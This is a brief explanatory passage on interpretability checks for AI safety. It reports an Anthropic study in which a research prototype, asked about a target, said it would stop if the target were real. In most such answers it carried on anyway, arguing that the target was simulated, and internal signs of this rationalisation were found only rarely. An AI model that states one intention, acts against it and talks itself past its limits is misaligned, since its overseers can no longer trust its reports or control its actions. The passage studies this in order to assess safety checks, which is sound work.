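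Examining a model's internal activity might eventually provide evidence that does not depend on guessing the right scenario. Anthropic tried this with the research prototype from its incidents, asking the model whether it would go on if it knew that its target was real. In 225 of 300 answers the model indicated that it would not, but in 210 of those it carried on anyway, usually by arguing that the target was simulated. Researchers found a stable internal sign of rationalisation in only 10 of the 210. They found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped, so the signal may be genuine. However, a check that detects one case in 21 is far too weak to certify that a model is safe.
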